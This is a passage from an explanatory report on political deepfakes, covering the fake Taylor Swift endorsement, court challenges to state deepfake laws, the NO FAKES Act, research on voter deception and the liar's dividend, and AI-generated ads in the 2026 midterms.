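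Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, has challenged both states' laws. In July 2024 he posted a video with an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice and labelled it a parody. Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, reshared Musk's post.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), a federal appeals court held that Kohls could not challenge Minnesota's law because his labelled videos fell outside it. Franson could, because the law arguably covered the copy she had shared without a label. On this reading, sharing a video without a label could be a crime even if its maker had posted it legally with one. The court still refused to suspend the law because Franson had waited more than sixteen months to ask. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

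The appeals court then declined to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page maintained by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The case was waiting for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X. In December 2025, the judge in X's case dismissed its argument that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law but did not address its First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. She found that X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*).

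California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two relevant laws on 17 September 2024, a month after Trump's post. One of them, AB 2839, allowed anyone who received materially deceptive election content to sue over it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against the state in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). The judge agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but ruled that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. It did not require proof of actual harm, and it let almost anyone sue.

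The judge also objected that AB 2839 punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not those that helped one. Even if the court had upheld it, the law would have been poorly suited to a false endorsement. It covered fakes of candidates, officials and voting equipment, whereas the poster showed Swift and was meant to make Trump look more popular.

California's AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a prominent disclaimer, and the court ruled that the state could not force satirists to add one. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), attributes the defeat of this law and a similar one in Hawaii to a lack of exemptions for satire, which oversimplifies the California case.

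The California ruling offers some support for a claim like Swift's. The judge named privacy and defamation suits as less restrictive ways to deal with deepfakes, and suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates who had actually been harmed. Under Tennessee's law, Swift would have sued over the use of her own likeness. But that law does not require deception or proof of harm either, so Trump could have challenged it as too broad on similar grounds.

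California's other law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to deal with deceptive election content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked the law because it conflicted with Section 230. The state appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

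### New attempts to protect likenesses

Congress may create a national right similar to Tennessee's. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to do so could face penalties of up to $750,000 per deepfake. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. TikTok and YouTube support it, but senators from both parties want changes to protect free speech. It had not become law by September 2026, according to Cravens and Stott.

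The bill probably would not cover the Uncle Sam poster, because it deals with highly realistic replicas and exempts parody. Ramsey argued in 2024 that an earlier draft should not let people claim parody when they would mislead a reasonable viewer about who appears in a recording. That change would help against a convincing video of Swift endorsing a candidate, but much less against a cartoonish picture.

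Swift has meanwhile turned to trademark law. In April 2026, her company applied to register recordings of her saying "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" as trademarks for entertainment services. Knobbe Martens' *Exploring Celebrity Rights, Trademark Law, and the NO-FAKES Act* reports a third application, for an image of her performing on stage.

Registration would strengthen her position against anyone who used close copies of the marks to sell related services. Cravens and Stott explain that it would not give her ownership of her voice or face in general. A campaign post would still raise the same problem of commercial purpose. The marks could be more useful outside court because, as Knobbe Martens notes, large platforms often act only on complaints about registered trademarks or copyrights.

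Swift's music has proved easier to control than her image. In early August 2026, the Trump campaign's TikTok account posted an apparently AI-generated clip of Donald and Melania Trump watching fireworks to her song "August". The campaign joked in the caption that Swift would be "super excited" about it. The post's audio went silent that Friday, and a live version of "Red" disappeared from a second post soon afterwards. By 9 August, at least ten of her songs had disappeared from posts by the campaign and the White House, according to Stereogum, which wrote that Swift's team appeared to be responsible.

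If Swift's team did ask for the removals, it is unclear what legal ground it used. Copyright is the most likely, because the owner of a recording can object to its use without proving that anyone was deceived or that the use was commercial. Copyright would have been little help with the poster, since the rights in any photograph behind it would normally belong to the photographer. To have the post taken down, Swift would also have needed the cooperation of Truth Social, whose largest shareholder in 2024 was Trump, as Davis Malm pointed out.

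## Do political deepfakes deceive voters, and how has their use changed since 2024?

It is not obvious that Trump's post misled voters, although election deepfake laws are based on the idea that fakes do. Some campaigners called the post deceptive, while other observers saw it as a joke that few people could have taken seriously. A political scientist suggested that such pictures can work as propaganda even on people who know they are fake.

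### Deception, joke or propaganda

Public Citizen had asked the FEC to regulate AI fakes. Its co-president, Lisa Gilbert, said in Associated Press' *Trump's post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement* that the images showed AI's power to create misinformation that "deceives and defrauds voters". Brookings' *'Childless Cat Lady' Taylor Swift's clapback warns against AI and deepfakes* (2024) also treated them as deceptive and expressed hope that Swift's complaint would push Congress to act.

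NPR called the poster "clearly fake" and thought many of the AI images Trump's supporters made were not meant literally. Litman, the law professor, thought the fake endorsement had fooled almost nobody.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told NPR that these images remind people "which side they're on". On this view, an image can reinforce political loyalties even if nobody believes it. Nyhan thought such images were unlikely to win over people who did not already lean towards Trump, but feared they could inflame those with the most extreme views. He worried most about depictions of violence, even obviously fake ones. Doug Heye, a Republican operative, saw talking about Taylor Swift as a good way for Trump to regain some attention in the week of Harris's convention, when she was dominating the news.

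None of these people cited a survey of who had believed the images. To test whether the post deceived people, a pollster could have asked in late August whether Swift had endorsed Trump, and compared the answers of people who had seen the post with those of similar people who had not. If hardly anyone in either group had said yes, the post would look more like a harmless joke. To test Nyhan's account, researchers would need to show some people the images, clearly marked as fake, and check whether their enthusiasm for Trump changes anyway.

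The evidence that people believed the images is weak. The Associated Press reported that some Swift fans responded to Trump's posts by saying they would vote for him, but they may have favoured him already. Some fans really did support Trump, so the images of crowds in T-shirts misled only people who overestimated how many did.

### What happened in 2024

Swift was one of many celebrities whose political endorsements were faked that year. By 20 September, the News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people to assess news, had listed 70 social media posts with fake celebrity endorsements or snubs, according to Chopra. One showed Lady Gaga with a "Trump 2024" sign. Another had the actor Morgan Freeman, a critic of Trump, saying that a second Trump term would be good for the country. There were also anti-Trump fakes, including altered photographs of Bruce Springsteen in a "Keep America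 Trumpless" shirt. Some of the posts drew millions of views, but view counts do not measure how many people believed them.

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, which included parodies, translated speeches and a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar material without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars per case.

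They used the Swift post as one of their two main examples. They wrote that anyone could have put a pro-Trump slogan on an existing picture of Swift or handed out free T-shirts at a rally. The poster supports their point, since its maker had added the original slogan in Photoshop.

Their argument is less convincing for the crowds. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but few hobbyists would spend that much on one joke. Kapoor and Narayanan's other example was a robocall in a fake Biden voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Its maker, a New Orleans street magician, said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Many more people can afford to make a fake at that price.

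Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that the supply of misinformation matters less than the demand for it. People readily accept and share even crude claims that suit their side, and the other side is very hard to convince of anything. AI does not make it cheaper to reach an audience. The Swift images fit this argument, because they reached Trump's followers only when he shared them.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the WIRED database may be missing many entries, and the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing. *Synthetic Politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead used detection software on images from election-related posts on X and flagged about 12% of them as AI-generated. Around 10% of users shared 80% of those images, and the most influential spreaders were more likely than others to lean right and to pay for X's premium service. Detection software makes mistakes,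 and many of the flagged images may have been jokes, so the 12% figure doesn't measure deception. It does show that AI images were far more common than a list of 78 cases suggests.

Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* objected both to the claim that political misinformation "is not an AI problem" and to the panic that preceded it, arguing that there was too little data on 2024 to settle the matter. The R Street Institute, a think tank, was more confident that deepfakes had caused no widespread disruption, partly because of months of public warnings. If that is right, the alarm that Kapoor and Narayanan thought excessive may have helped make the fakes less effective.

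### Experiments on persuasion and labels

Experiments show more clearly whether deepfakes can fool people, at least under artificial conditions. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, tested 5,750 Americans with an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. Some participants watched a deepfake video of the scandal, while others heard audio or read text. Up to half of those who saw the video found it credible, but it was no more convincing than the audio or text. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reported a compatible result from Utah Valley University.

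These findings support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that the technology is little more deceptive than older methods of lying. They are hardly reassuring, though, since the older methods also deceived many people. Participants saw the fake with nothing to contradict it, whereas news organisations were debunking Trump's post within a day.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested something closer to Nyhan's idea in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three online experiments, each with fewer than 300 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. Some first read a warning that this particular video was fake. Most participants still relied on the video when they judged whether the person was guilty, and so did people who said they believed the warning.

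Clark and Lewandowsky's study is the best evidence here that a fake can influence people who know it is one, but the finding may not apply to politics. Viewers knew nothing else about the person in the video, whereas most voters have known of Trump and Swift for years. Clark and Lewandowsky also could not rule out that participants used the video because the task seemed to call for it.

The Express Tribune (2026) reported that other research also suggests disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading voters. This is a problem for the many states whose election deepfake laws rely on labels. Labels can still be useful because they tell viewers how a picture was made, but lawmakers should not expect them to cancel its effect.

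### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, people can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

On 11 August 2024, a week before he posted the Swift images, Trump falsely claimed on Truth Social that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at an airport rally in Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had filmed them. The Swift images he then posted included AI-generated crowds, which he presented as support for himself.

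He has made similar claims as president. Novak (2026), in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI*, collected several from 2026:

- On 15 March, Trump said that a rally in Iran for the country's assassinated Supreme Leader was "totally AI-generated" and had never taken place.
- On 17 March, he said that the BBC had used AI to put words in his mouth. The BBC had in fact joined two parts of his speech of 6 January 2021. The edit was arguably misleading, so he had a fair complaint without mentioning AI.
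- On 14 July, a Fox News reporter asked him about images of missile fragments at an Iranian school, where a strike had killed around 150 people by the United Nations' count. Trump answered that the images might be AI-generated. There was no evidence of that, and independent researchers had concluded that the missile was a Tomahawk, which US forces use and Iran does not.

In the July case, Trump only had to say that the images could be fake.

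*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of a politician's real scandal and then read an invented response from that politician. Dismissing the story as misinformation raised support among members of both parties, and it helped more than an apology or silence. But it worked mainly against written reports and largely failed against video.

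It is unclear how long video will keep that advantage. The experiments predate the realistic AI video of 2025 and 2026, and viewers who have since seen many convincing fakes may be more willing to believe a politician who says a video is fake. The experiments also dealt with politicians defending themselves against a scandal, which fits the questions about the school strike better than the case of the Harris crowd, where Trump was belittling an opponent.

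Farid, the forensics specialist, told NPR that people who constantly see realistic fakes may start to doubt everything. Schiff and colleagues found no drop in general trust in the media after a single false denial. But Farid was describing the effect of years of exposure, which a short survey experiment cannot measure.

### AI images from the White House

In August 2024, Trump could say that other people had made the images. Since he returned to office in January 2025, official White House accounts have published AI-generated images too. Many are cartoons, and some of Trump's own posts are obvious fantasy, such as an October 2025 video in which he dumps excrement on protesters. Novak thought other posts were probably attempts to deceive, including a video about a miraculous "medbed".

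The sharpest dispute came in January 2026, when the account of Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The White House then posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong crying (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*). When critics objected, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote that the "memes will continue".

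David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke to avoid criticism. That excuse is harder to accept here than it was for the Uncle Sam poster, because the altered photograph was realistic, showed an actual event and came from a government account. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said that people who spend much of their time online would recognise a meme at once, while their grandparents might not and would ask about it. Even by his account, some viewers will take the picture for real, at least at first.

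### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns began spending heavily on AI-generated ads in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found that less than $50,000 was spent on such ads in the 2024 campaigns. That total would not have included Trump's Swift post, which was not a paid ad. By 11 October 2026, the group had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI, on which sponsors had spent more than $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

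The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having staff look for signs of AI, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They called their total an undercount because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI. The total includes ads whether AI supplied a stock shot of a handshake or a fake speech by an opponent, so $137 million is not the amount campaigns spent on deepfakes.

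Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to the final total published after the election (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That is still less than 2% of the more than $10 billion spent on political advertising (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

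Republican sponsors paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12%. Only 27% of the ads disclosed that they used AI. In a survey that the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants published that month, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said.

Whether an ad discloses its use of AI is a poor guide to its fairness, as two Senate races described in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) show. In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, ran an ad with deepfakes of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. The ad mocked his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. It did not mention AI, and Georgia law did not require it to. Ossoff called for the ad to be taken down and warned of a "slippery slope" towards the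 destruction of truth in political debate.

In Michigan, an ad by a group called Front Line Action showed the Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a made-up family photograph and at a board game whose cards included "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud. The group said it had based the ad on El-Sayed's public statements and on records about him and his associates. A viewer who noticed the disclaimer would know that the game never took place, but not whether El-Sayed held the views on the cards. The Ossoff ad hid its use of AI but made a much milder accusation.

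Some ads mixed real words with invented scenes, as Trump's screenshots had mixed real photographs with fake ones. In Texas, an ad from the Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, appearing to rewrite the Book of Genesis and draw in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal noted that the ad drew on Talarico's past remarks. A notice about AI appeared only after 20 seconds.

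Several factors may explain the growth. Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than conventional ones, and Axios reported that the White House's digital team set the tone for the party (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the administration's regular use of AI imagery was a "normalizing force". Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, pointed instead to Republicans' more favourable view of the technology (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). None of them traced the change to the Swift post, and cheaper, better tools might have produced much of it anyway.

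The ads do not seem to have prevented heavy losses in November for Republicans, who used them most. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that the ads had no effect on voters, but election results alone cannot establish that. El País had reported in September that more Republicans regretted nominating Paxton and expected to lose the seat. The ads might have lost Talarico some votes in a race he won for other reasons, or gained him sympathy. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had yet to try much of what it could do.
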